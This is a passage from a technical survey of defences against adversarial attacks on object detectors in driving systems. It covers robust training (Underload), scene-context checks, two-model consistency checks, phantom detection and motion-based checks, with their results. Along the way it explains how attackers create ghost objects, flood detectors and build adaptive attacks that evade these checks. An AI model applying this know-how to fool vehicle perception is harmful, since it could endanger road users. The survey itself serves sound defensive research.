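During training, Underload uses a mask to set the perturbation to zero over each labelled object, so the attack changes mainly the background. Wang, Wang and colleagues chose the background because ghosts form there most easily. They define a region's margin as the smallest change to the image that would raise a ghost's score in that region to the detection threshold, and argue that the margin is smaller on average for background than for areas that real objects occupy.

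Their evidence comes from watching attacks develop step by step. Ghosts appeared first in the background, including the plain strips that pad an image to the required shape, and only later on top of real objects. This pattern was clearest on BDD (Berkeley DeepDrive), a collection of driving images in which vehicles and pedestrians are mostly small and background fills much of the picture.

The background also affects how easily ghosts can be created. In a further test, they tried to create ghost cars and ghost boats in four images. Cars were much easier to create on a race track, and boats on a beach. In a picture of an aeroplane in a blue sky, boats were slightly easier, perhaps because the sky resembles the sea. In a black image there was no difference. An attacker who picks a class that suits the scene can therefore create more ghosts with a smaller change. Such ghosts would presumably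 also be harder to catch by checking whether an object fits its surroundings.

Training starts from an ordinary pre-trained detector. For each batch of images, Underload computes the masked attack and adjusts the weights to lower the detector's full loss on the attacked images, including the parts for labels and box positions. After a set number of passes through the training data, it counts the boxes the attack still produces, changes the size of the masks and starts again from the pre-trained weights. Larger masks leave more of each image unperturbed, which preserves accuracy on clean images but allows an attack to produce more boxes. A sensible procedure would start with small masks, enlarge them step by step, and keep the last detector that stays under the device's limit.

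The published description is inconsistent about how the mask size changes during training. In the text, training starts with the largest masks and then shrinks them, but the algorithm adds a fixed amount to the mask size in each round, next to a comment that reads "reduce mask size". The algorithm continues while the number of boxes is below the limit, which makes sense only if the masks grow, even though starting with the largest masks makes sense only if they shrink. Read literally, it also returns the first detector that reaches or exceeds the limit, not the last one that stays within it. The conference version repeats these problems from the preprint. A developer who wants to use Underload has to work out the intended procedure from the experiments.

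The most useful of these experiments, on VOC, varied the masks from 10 to 150 percent of the objects' size. As the masks grew, the number of boxes under attack rose, and so did accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack also rose at first, peaking when the masks were about 90 percent of the objects' size. Wang, Wang and colleagues had expected it to fall from the start, since larger masks leave more of the image unprotected. They conjecture that an attacker can hardly create ghosts inside a mask smaller than the object, so extending the mask to the object's outline helps the attacker little.

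The smallest masks are therefore best for speed, because they allow the fewest boxes, but masks of about 90 percent give the best accuracy under attack. The device's limit is meant to determine the mask size, so a faster device should get a detector trained with larger masks. But Wang, Wang and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each combination of model and dataset, with no breakdown by device, so it is hard to tell whether the hardware model changed any of the detectors they tested.

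### Accuracy on attacked and clean images

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested small versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, trained on VOC, COCO and BDD and attacked with Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload. For comparison, they trained the same models with MTD and with OOD, their name for Choi and Tian's method. The table gives mAP50 for YOLOv5s.

| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | MTD | OOD | Underload |
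|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | none | 73.3 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
| VOC | Daedalus | 12.8 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| VOC | Phantom Sponges | 7.5 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| VOC | Overload | 4.5 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 53.3 |
| BDD | none | 50.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| BDD | Daedalus | 6.4 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 28.8 |
| BDD | Phantom Sponges | 7.6 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| BDD | Overload | 4.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 | 26.5 |

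MTD already provides most of the protection, although the attacks it trains on are not designed to create ghost objects. On VOC, it raises mAP under Overload from 4.5 to 49.4, and Underload adds another 3.9 points. Underload's main improvement on VOC is in accuracy on clean images, which falls by 4.4 points, compared with 15.6 and 17.4 for the older methods.

This advantage almost disappears on BDD, where Underload loses 16.1 points, nearly a third of the undefended detector's score, and ends up less than one point above MTD and OOD. This is probably because the objects are small. Masks over small vehicles cover little of the image, so Underload trains on almost the same attacked images as OOD. Masking therefore helps YOLOv5s least on BDD, the test collection closest to what a vehicle's camera records.

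Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.4 to 16.1 points. The smallest drop is the often-quoted result for YOLOv5s on VOC. YOLOv8s loses 9.9 points on VOC and 14.1 on BDD. YOLOv3t, the least accurate of the three models on clean images without the defence, falls from 30.4 to 18.3 on BDD, a relative loss of 40 percent.

Underload has the highest mAP of the three defences in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and attack, but in ten of them it leads the next best by less than one point. *Can't Slow Me Down* states in its supplement that the experiments were repeated five times, but gives no measure of how much the results varied. The main tests allow boxes to overlap by up to 0.60 before NMS deletes one, and the supplement adds results for other NMS settings. At the more common limit of 0.45, MTD does slightly better than Underload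 against Daedalus (50.9 vs 50.5), while Underload still leads against the other two attacks.

These mAP figures reflect the detection of real objects more than the number of ghosts, because low-scoring ghosts barely affect mAP. The attack settings, which Wang, Wang and colleagues took from Phantom Sponges, appear to put no weight on preserving real objects, so the undefended detectors lose most of them and their mAP collapses. A defence against a flood that spared the real objects would have to be judged by a different measure.

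### Speed under attack

Processing time is a more direct measure of whether Underload stops a flood. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that on the Jetson Orin NX the defence restores the rate from 13 to 43 frames a second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 ms. With the defence, the three YOLO generations took 13, 17 and 23 ms, all within the 33.3 ms available at 30 frames a second. Times on a Jetson Xavier NX, a desktop card and an A100 also returned close to those for clean images.

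Developers often convert a trained detector into a format that runs faster on particular hardware, so the supplement also reports tests of two such formats, ONNX and TensorRT. The table gives TensorRT inference times in milliseconds, with and without the Overload attack.

| Detector | Device | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Underload, clean | Underload, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
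| YOLOv5s | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv8s | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

On the Xavier NX, the attack makes the undefended YOLOv5s detector more than 13 times slower, while the defended one takes only 1 ms longer than on clean images. The defended detector runs as fast as the original when there is no attack.

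Even without a defence, the attack adds at most 3.5 ms to YOLOv8s on any device, which is consistent with the smaller number of boxes that YOLOv8 can propose. The case for Underload on this model therefore depends on accuracy. On VOC, it raises mAP under Overload from 7.7 to 66.5 but lowers it by 9.9 points on clean images. Whether the delays on older models matter in deployed systems is disputed.

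Ghosts can remain even when processing time is normal. A detector could report 50 ghost cars without a measurable slowdown, and they would still go to the tracker and perhaps to the software that decides when to brake. The timings support Underload as a defence against delay, but the main results do not include a count of the ghosts that remain after training, so they do not show how well it protects decisions.

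### Larger perturbations

Wang, Wang and colleagues used a much smaller perturbation budget in training than in testing. The training attack, a four-step PGD attack, could change each value by at most 1/255. For a 640 by 640 pixel colour image with values between 0 and 1, this limits the total change (L2 norm) to about 4.3. The test attacks had total budgets of 10 to 70, and the standard setting of 70 is about 16 times the training budget.

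By their account, attacks with budgets of 10 and 20 are too weak to push background regions over the threshold, even in an undefended detector. The training attacks were weaker still, so they can't have created many complete ghosts. They still helped, probably because the objectness loss also counts scores below the threshold. If an attack raises an empty box's score from 0.01 to 0.05, no ghost appears, but the loss goes up. When a detector learns to keep such scores down, an attacker has to raise them further to create a ghost.

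The supplement shows how this protection holds up as the budget grows. These are mAP50 figures for YOLOv5s on VOC.

| Total budget | Overload: undefended | Overload: MTD | Overload: Underload | Daedalus: undefended | Daedalus: MTD | Daedalus: Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 73.0 | 57.6 | 68.7 |
| 20 | 66.1 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 57.5 | 68.4 |
| 30 | 51.2 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 66.6 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
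| 50 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 41.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 12.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

Underload loses almost no accuracy up to a budget of 30. Its accuracy then drops quickly, by nearly 12 points between 50 and 70 under Daedalus. MTD starts much lower but declines more slowly. Underload's lead over MTD under Daedalus shrinks from 11.1 points at a budget of 10 to 0.2 points at 70, and MTD might well do better at larger budgets, though there are no results above 70.

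In the table, the undefended detector is still more accurate than the defended one at a budget of 10. Underload becomes more accurate at a budget of 20 under Overload and 30 under Daedalus. Larger perturbations are easier for a person to see, but in a vehicle nobody may be looking at the camera image.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker with access to the hardened detector would compute the perturbation for its new weights. *Can't Slow Me Down* does not state, in its main text or supplement, whether the test attacks did this. One figure suggests that they did, at least in the experiment on mask size, because it shows perturbations that Overload generated for different mask sizes, with more ghosts for larger masks. The drop from 68.9 to 53.3 under Overload is also weak evidence that they did, since flood patterns computed for one model often fail on another. If the attacks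 were computed for the original weights, the results would greatly overstate the protection.

Even recomputed attacks would only be existing attacks with their usual losses, whereas an adaptive attack would be designed around the defence. Against Underload, it could target the area under the masks, which training never perturbs and which Wang, Wang and colleagues themselves call unprotected. Ghosts are harder to create there, but a large object that fills much of the frame gives the attacker plenty of room. An attacker could also choose ghost classes that suit the background, or use a patch, which is not held to the limit of 1/255 per value used in training. Patches are a particular concern because Wu and colleagues found poor transfer between types of pattern.

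In a September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been tested against an adaptive attacker trying to cause delay. They cite two studies of adversarial training in language models that stop computing early once they are confident of an answer. In one, the training brought computation under attack back to its normal level, but accuracy fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. In the other, an audit called WAFFLE, adversarial training failed, and cleaning the input worked better. These models are very different from object detectors, but the results are a reason not to assume that adversarial training will withstand a determined attacker.

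Independent evidence on Underload is also lacking. Gu and colleagues list its gain from 13 to 43 frames a second among the direct measurements of latency, but the figure comes from Underload's developers. The survey marks three other defences as independently evaluated. That evaluation, EVADE, tested image cleaning, compression and a limit on the number of detections, but not robust training.

Later work has instead followed up a side experiment in which Wang, Wang and colleagues ran DETR and a faster variant, RT-DETR, on images tiled with up to 100 copies of an apple, a dog or a person. Neither detector uses NMS, and the processing time hardly changed. The team suggests that such detectors may not share the weakness as long as the number of boxes stays within the hardware's capacity. *TrackFlood* (2026) confirms that the detector itself does not slow down, but shows that an attacker can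 overload the tracker behind it. Its main tests use a budget of 8/255, and a separate stress test uses 32/255. Underload's largest test budget, about 16/255 when spread evenly, lies between the two.

Robust training could reduce the work for both NMS and the tracker, because neither has to process a ghost that the detector never reports. But the timings for Underload cover only the network and NMS, not the tracker. Gu and colleagues found that each defence they reviewed protects one stage and leaves others exposed, and that nobody had shown that any defence limits an attack's workload across the whole system.

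## Checking each object against the rest of the image

A consistency check tests whether a reported object fits other evidence. Unlike robust training, which makes the detector report fewer ghosts, it does not change the detector. Some checks need several frames or a second sensor, but the simplest ones use only the camera image the detector has just processed.

Attackers use PGD to raise the score of a box until the detector reports an object there, but the usual loss does not require that object to fit the scene. A ghost may therefore fool the detector and still be out of place, like a boat at a road junction. Checking each object against the rest of the image can catch such a ghost, so an attacker who wants to fool the check must also make the ghost fit the scene. Developers can add this check without retraining the detector, so the detector keeps its accuracy on clean images, which adversarial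 training often lowers.

The main drawback of a check is its false alarms. If the system discards every object that fails, a false alarm removes a real object, possibly a pedestrian. A check that judges each object lets the system drop the ghost and keep the rest of the list, while one that judges only the whole image can show that something is wrong but not which object is false. The vehicle may then stop, which could be what the attacker wanted.

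### Learning which objects belong together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe SCEME, the check they propose in *Connecting the Dots*, as the first defence for object detectors to use scene context. Their main example is a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that the detector labels it a speed limit sign. Stop signs, unlike speed limit signs, tend to stand near zebra crossings and street nameplates, so the wrong label doesn't fit the surroundings.

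SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each one. The check links every region to every other region and to the scene as a whole, and updates each region's features with information from the rest. Small components called gates control how much of the original features to keep and how much to take from elsewhere, so their values record how a region relates to its surroundings. SCEME joins these values to the region's own features r in a context profile:

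x = [r, γ_u1, γ_u2, γ_r1, γ_r2]

The four γ terms are the gate values, two for updating and two for resetting. For each class, Li and colleagues train an autoencoder on profiles from clean images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The one for speed limit signs reconstructs the profile of a real speed limit sign well, but does badly on the profile of a stop sign mislabelled as one. At run time, SCEME uses the autoencoder for the class the detector reported and flags the region if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

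*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes SCENE-BERT as a replacement for SCEME, which needs retraining whenever Faster R-CNN changes and does not work with YOLO. SCENE-BERT uses only the list of detections, so it does not depend on the internals of one detector. It divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid and turns each object into a "word" made of its class and its grid cell. The 80 classes in the COCO collection give a vocabulary of 720 words. An image becomes a sentence such as "car in cell 4, car in cell 5, person in cell 6".

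They trained a language model to predict hidden words in such sentences, which were written from the correct labels of clean images. To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides one object at a time and records the model's confidence in the hidden word. The image's score is the lowest of these values. If a detector adds a boat to the street above, the model gives "boat" almost no confidence, and the image fails the check.

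Both teams report their results as AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that the check rates a randomly chosen attacked example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. SCEME's figures are per region, and SCENE-BERT's are per image.

| Check | Detector | Data | Appearing | Hiding | Mislabelling |
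|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME, digital attack | Faster R-CNN | VOC | 0.869 | 0.981 | 0.938 |
| SCEME, digital attack | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.886 | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| SCEME, simulated stickers | Faster R-CNN | VOC | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| SCEME, simulated stickers | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.989 |
| SCENE-BERT, digital attack | Faster R-CNN | VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| SCENE-BERT, digital attack | YOLO | VOC | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
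| SCENE-BERT, digital attack | Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| SCENE-BERT, digital attack | YOLO | COCO | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Ghosts are the hardest digital attack for SCEME to detect. SCENE-BERT has more difficulty with hidden objects, because COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average and removing one rarely makes the others look odd. When Yin and colleagues converted SCEME's results to whole-image scores, the two checks performed almost equally on ghosts in VOC (0.87 for SCEME, 0.88 for SCENE-BERT). The labels and rough positions used by SCENE-BERT therefore provided about as much evidence of a ghost as the detector's internal features used by SCEME.

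Explicit context explains only part of SCEME's success. Using the region's own features alone, it detected digital ghosts with an AUC of 0.828 on VOC and 0.810 on COCO, although those features also carry some information about the surroundings. A check that ignores context had an AUC below 0.6 for the same ghosts. It compares the classifier's output before and after smoothing the image and reducing its colours.

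SCEME detects ghosts much better when they overlap a real object. For digital ghosts that overlapped one with an IoU between 0.4 and 0.5, its AUC was 0.924 on VOC and 0.910 on COCO. For ghosts that overlapped nothing, the AUC fell to 0.748 and 0.769. A ghost on top of a real car conflicts with the other regions that cover the car, but on bare road there is nothing nearby for it to conflict with. An attacker who wants a vehicle to brake would probably place the ghost on bare road.

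SCENE-BERT has a related weakness. Yin and colleagues left out images with a single object, because the method treats objects as words and a lone word has no context. The check therefore cannot test a pedestrian detected on an otherwise empty road, perhaps the plainest example of a dangerous ghost.

### False alarms and speed

AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a vehicle has to use one. Li and colleagues report detection rates for 1,000 altered stop signs, all of which Faster R-CNN mislabelled. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of clean regions, SCEME caught 54 percent of the altered signs. It caught 74 percent at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and 93 percent at 10 percent. They don't report these rates for ghosts, but SCEME's AUC for ghosts is lower against digital attacks, so it would probably catch a smaller share of them.

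Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is high for a camera that runs continuously. If it records 30 frames a second with ten real objects in each, and the check examines one region per object, it will raise a false alarm about every three seconds on average. A tracker can bridge a single missing detection, but an object that looks suspicious in one frame will often look much the same in the next, so false alarms may occur in several consecutive frames.

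Neither team reports a running time. Yin and colleagues say SCENE-BERT is faster than SCEME because it processes the detected objects, usually a handful, while SCEME processes hundreds of proposed regions.

### Ghosts that suit the scene

The main objection to learned context is that an attacker can choose a false object that fits the scene. Yin and colleagues found examples among the attacks their method missed. One changed a person into a horse, but the list of objects still looked normal because people and horses often appear together. SCENE-BERT also wrongly flagged a genuine picture of a person lying on a cow near a boat. They regard both errors as a basic limit of the method, since it measures how usual a scene is, not whether someone has tampered with it.

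Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also worked on SCENE-BERT, then showed in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* that attackers can deliberately exploit this limit. They tested a simple check that accepts a list of classes if every pair in it has appeared together in the training images. Their attack changes several labels at once so that the false label plausibly fits with the others, and it needs no feedback from the target system.

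They tested the attack on 500 VOC images with two to six objects each, and counted it as successful only if it produced the intended label and passed the check. At perturbation budgets of 20/255 and above, it succeeded about nine times in ten against a detector the attacker had full access to, and between roughly a quarter and three-fifths of the time against unfamiliar detectors. Attacks that ignored context succeeded in about a third of cases even with full access, so the check stops many of them. All the rates were lower at a budget of 10/255.

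In these experiments, the attacker relabels real objects and inserts no ghosts. The experiments also assume that the attacker and the defender share an idea of which objects go together, which Cai and colleagues concede is rarely true in practice. However, inserting a ghost looks easier than relabelling an object, because adding one more pedestrian to a busy street requires no other change, whereas relabelling a crossing as a boat requires changing the stop sign next to it too. Mingjun Yin, who led the SCENE-BERT work, also led the work on the 2022 appearing attack designed to evade context checks.

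Yin and colleagues had already argued that an attack which respects context takes more effort to build, because it must satisfy an extra constraint, and that it does less harm, because a vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid hitting it. The second argument is reasonable for relabelled objects but fails for ghosts, because the ghosts most likely to make a vehicle brake are pedestrians, cars and stop signs, which are all common on roads. Yin and colleagues themselves mention a false stop sign in the middle of a road as potentially disastrous.

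Cai and colleagues recommend richer models of context that include the relative size and position of objects and their relation to the background. In the earlier work, adding the coarse grid position raised SCENE-BERT's AUC for all three types of attack, which is some evidence for this approach. A richer model leaves the attacker fewer believable ghosts to choose from, but a ghost pedestrian of the right size on a pavement would still pass.

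### Comparing two models on one image

Checking whether a second model detects the same object can catch even a plausible ghost. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and colleagues compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel and also gives it a box and a label. Many driving systems already run both. A perturbation computed for one model usually affects the other differently.

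The check pairs a detection with a segmented object if their labels match and their boxes overlap by more than a set IoU, for example 0.5. Let P be the number of pairs, N_det the number of objects from the detector and N_seg the number from the segmentation model. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of P/N_det and P/N_seg, which simplifies to

C = 2P / (N_det + N_seg)

If C falls below a threshold, the system treats the image as attacked. When both models report the same ten objects, C is 20/20, or 1. If an attack makes the detector miss five of them and report 15 ghosts, P falls to 5 and N_det rises to 20, so C is 10/30, or 0.33.

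Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images from BDD100k, with PGD attacks at a budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs were similar models. An attack on one also corrupted the other's output, but in a different way, so the two lists hardly matched. When the models were very different, the second model's output often stayed close to correct and the lists agreed more. Weaker attacks were harder to detect, though they also did less damage.

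These results do not separate appearing, hiding and mislabelling attacks. The attack produced many ghosts and many missed objects in the same image. A single ghost would be much harder to detect. If both models find the same ten real objects and the detector adds one ghost, C is 20/21, or 0.95. That is higher than the average of 0.91 for clean images with one of the tested pairs, so the image with the ghost would seem more consistent than the average clean one.

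The system could instead flag each object that has no partner, but discarding all of these would remove many more real objects than SCEME does at its strictest setting. On clean images, an average of about 9 percent of all objects reported by that pair have no partner (this share is 1 − C). Some are ordinary mistakes by one of the models, and others are real objects that only one model found.

Chen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which tries to fool both models while making their outputs agree. It raised the average score to 0.52, compared with 0.1 for an attack on the detector alone. The check still had an AUC of 0.95 when the attack weighted agreement most heavily. This is stronger evidence than there is for most defences in this field. But the attack was designed to ruin both outputs across the whole image. An attacker who wants one ghost pedestrian only needs to make both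 models report it in the same place, which would leave C at 1. Chen and colleagues did not test this case.

The two models together processed 20 frames a second, which is too slow for a camera that records 30. A Faster R-CNN rebuilt along the lines of RobustDet processed 11 frames a second on the same hardware. Chen and colleagues also compare the two defences' detection rates, 99.9 percent for their check and 19 percent for the robust detector. The comparison is unfair because the robust detector has to list the objects correctly despite an attack, while the check only has to detect the attack and still leaves the vehicle without a reliable list of objects.

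In a road test, researchers drove towards a printed stop sign altered to mislead the detector. The alteration worked at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign and the check logged the attack. Because the sign was a real object, the test gives little evidence about ghost objects.

### Light, surface, depth and context

An attacker can also create a ghost without computing any perturbation, by showing the camera a picture of a real object. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), used projectors and digital billboards to attack two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. Tesla's autopilot stopped the car in the middle of a road in response to a stop sign that appeared for 125 ms in a billboard advertisement. It also braked from 18 to 14 miles an hour for a pedestrian projected onto the road. The attack requires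 equipment costing a few hundred dollars and no access to the detector.

Comparing two models offers little protection here, because the picture looks like a stop sign and a detector and a segmentation model will probably both report one in the same place. The ghost can be distinguished from a real sign because it has no physical body. Nassi and colleagues therefore built GhostBusters, a committee of four small convolutional networks that examine a reported object using only the camera. Each network checks one cue: the light the object reflects, the surface it appears on, its depth, or its immediate surroundings.

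A fifth network makes the final decision. According to *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, a patent document that covers the same four-part design, this network receives the internal features of the other four, not just their final outputs. It can therefore weigh weak evidence from one cue against evidence from the others. If it classifies the object as a projection, it sends a warning to the vehicle's decision-making system. Using specialised networks also makes the system less likely to rely on a single feature and fail whenever that feature is missing.

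Take a stop sign projected onto a tree beside a road with several cars. The detector reports a stop sign and some cars, a common combination that SCENE-BERT would be likely to accept. GhostBusters examines the sign more closely:

- **Surface:** leaves and bark show through the red, where a real sign has smooth painted metal. This is the clearest cue.
- **Depth:** a real sign is flat, but the branches that carry the picture lie at different distances.
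- **Light:** the brightness comes from a projector lamp, so it differs from that of a painted sign in the same daylight or street lighting.
- **Context:** there are branches around the sign and no post below it.

On a billboard, the same sign would be on a smooth, flat surface, so the surface and depth cues would be much weaker. The check would have to rely mostly on the surrounding advertisement and the light from the screen. A clean white wall would be harder still, since only the light and the missing post would look wrong.

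GhostBusters detected 99.4 percent of phantoms at a threshold that produced no false alarms in the test. An earlier version, described in a January 2020 preprint (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020), used only context, surface and reflected light and had an AUC of 0.99. All these figures are for appearing attacks. GhostBusters examines only objects that the detector has reported, so it cannot find hidden ones, and it is not designed to correct labels.

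If a check raises no false alarms on n real objects in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A test on 3,000 real signs with no false alarms would therefore be compatible with a rate of 0.1 percent, which in the earlier calculation meant a false alarm every three seconds. The check also has to run its networks for each object it examines, so the amount of computation depends on how many objects the detector reports.

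It is less clear how GhostBusters would handle a ghost made by PGD, since there is no picture of a sign to examine. The box might contain only sky with faint noise, which resembles neither a real sign nor the projected signs that the committee was built to recognise.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, could make such checks more general. A developer could give the model the image and the reported box, and have it classify the object as a physical sign, part of an advertisement or a projection. This would not require a separate network for each cue, and the model might also recognise that a box contains only sky. But the attacker could try to fool this model too, and its output has to arrive in time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in one second, so a model that takes a second to run is of little use for an emergency stop. It might still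 help with objects that first appear far away.

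## Checking objects over time and against other sensors

A ghost that looks real in one image may still turn out to be false when the system checks it against the next few images or another sensor. A real object moves as objects of its kind do, blocks the view of whatever is behind it, and reflects laser pulses as well as daylight. Many driving systems already collect this evidence, because they track objects from frame to frame and carry LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses.

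### Motion that fits the class

The simplest check over time is to wait for repeated detections. A tracker usually starts a track only after the detector has reported an object in six consecutive frames, and deletes it only after 60 frames without a match, according to Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*. At 30 frames a second, that is 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds. The stop sign that Nassi and colleagues flashed on a billboard for 125 ms would appear in only about four frames, too few to start a track. But waiting doesn't stop a ghost that lasts, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road, and once the tracker has started tracking a ghost, it may keep the track for two seconds after the attack ends.

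PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) present in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, also examines how the object moves. It describes the object in each frame by four numbers, the centre, height and width of its bounding box:

b = (x, y, h, w)

A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, classifies the object from the sequence of these boxes alone. If the network's result is "car" and the detector's is "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a person crossing in front of a waiting vehicle moves slowly from one side of the image to the other, while an object that stays in the centre of the image as the vehicle drives at 40 miles an hour is almost certainly another vehicle.

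On BDD100K driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 5 percent of harmless objects. Man and colleagues also put adversarial patches on cars to make YOLOv3 report them as people. PercepGuard caught more than 99 percent of these attacks when the attacker did not try to evade the defence.

They also tested an adaptive attacker who knows PercepGuard's weights and optimises the patch to change both the label and the shape of the box. A tall, narrow box can pass for a pedestrian, especially if the car ahead hardly moves in the image because it is driving at the same speed. To counter this, they added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's input. The table gives detection rates against adaptive attackers.

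| Input to PercepGuard | Data | Attacker controls | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | real videos | camera, large patch | 85.7% |
| Boxes only | real videos | camera, pattern over half the image | 42.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | simulation | camera, large patch | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | simulation | camera, pattern over half the image | 96.9% |
| Boxes and speeds | simulation | camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
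| Boxes and speeds | simulation | camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Boxes and speeds | simulation | all three | 72.7% |

The vehicle's own speed matters most, because PercepGuard can already partly infer relative speed from how fast a box grows. Part of the apparent gain from adding speeds may come from the switch to simulated videos, the only ones that included speeds.

PercepGuard targets mislabelled objects, and Man and colleagues claim only that it could potentially detect created ones. Their road tests offer some evidence that it can. They showed pictures of people and stop signs on the back of a moving truck, using a monitor or a projector, and YOLOv3 often detected the pictures as real objects. PercepGuard missed two of these ghosts, both people, when the two vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. It caught all the stop signs, which should not move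 along the road.

How well this works against other ghosts probably depends on where the attacker puts the pattern. A sticker on the lens keeps a ghost at the same place in the image while the vehicle drives, which is unusual for a pedestrian or a sign but normal for a car ahead. A picture projected onto the road stays in place and looks larger as the vehicle approaches, as a person standing still would.

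Other groups found PercepGuard much less reliable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, reports that PercepGuard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.781 on 147 sequences of cars disguised as pedestrians. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly to mislead the software that predicts the object's path. PercepGuard detected it in 4 of 400 scenes. An adaptive version of *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on cameras that follow a single target, cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8 percent, which is lower than the rate at which it flags harmless objects. These attacks show that false boxes can move believably, although none of them creates a ghost.

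Later defences compare more evidence. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) also checks an object's parts, such as a person's pose, and reports that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views, where a ghost in one camera's image should be missing from its neighbour's. Attacks have also improved. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose appearance changes with the viewing angle, so that the detector reports smooth motion that is not happening and the vehicle brakes for no reason. The paper concludes that checks over time and extra sensors reduce this weakness but do not remove it.

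### Several frames to find a vanished object

AdROD, the randomised set of detectors by Wu and colleagues, uses several frames for the opposite purpose, to find real objects that the detector has stopped reporting. Its on-demand mode follows each object with a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and size from its motion. Real objects usually shrink, leave the image or pass behind something before they disappear. If one vanishes abruptly, AdROD keeps predicting its position, and after three frames without a match it runs the extra detectors to look for it.

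In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 5.8 percent of frames when the extra detectors ran on demand and in 2.5 percent when they ran all the time. During the attack, the on-demand mode took about five times as long per frame as an ordinary detector, and the permanent mode took about 13 times as long. With no attack, the on-demand mode added only 3 percent to the processing time.

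This does not help against ghosts, and attackers may be able to use ghosts against it. Wu and colleagues note that a short-lived false detection can also trigger the extra detectors, which then search for an object that was never there. If the search keeps failing, AdROD issues a warning and switches the extra detectors off. An attacker could perhaps flash a few ghosts to waste computation, or to disable the defence before hiding a real object, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

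### What waiting costs on the road

Every frame a check waits for is distance travelled. The table converts the waiting times into metres.

| Wait | Time | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frames at 20 per second | 0.15 s | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Five frames at 30 per second | 0.17 s | 2.3 m | 4.6 m |
| Six frames at 30 per second | 0.20 s | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Five frames at 5 per second | 1.00 s | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

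The second row is the delay that Man and colleagues state for PercepGuard. The last row is closer to what they tested, because both of their video datasets have five frames a second, so objects had about a second to move over five frames. At 30 frames a second, five frames would give objects a sixth of that time, and PercepGuard might need more frames to tell a person from a car.

In simulated driving tests by Wu and colleagues, the vehicle began to stop only after it had detected a stop sign in three frames. Without an attack, it still stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. The further wait in AdROD's on-demand mode began to matter at 40 km/h, where the vehicle in rare cases failed to stop at an attacked sign. This happened more often when the detector ran only 5 to 10 times a second.

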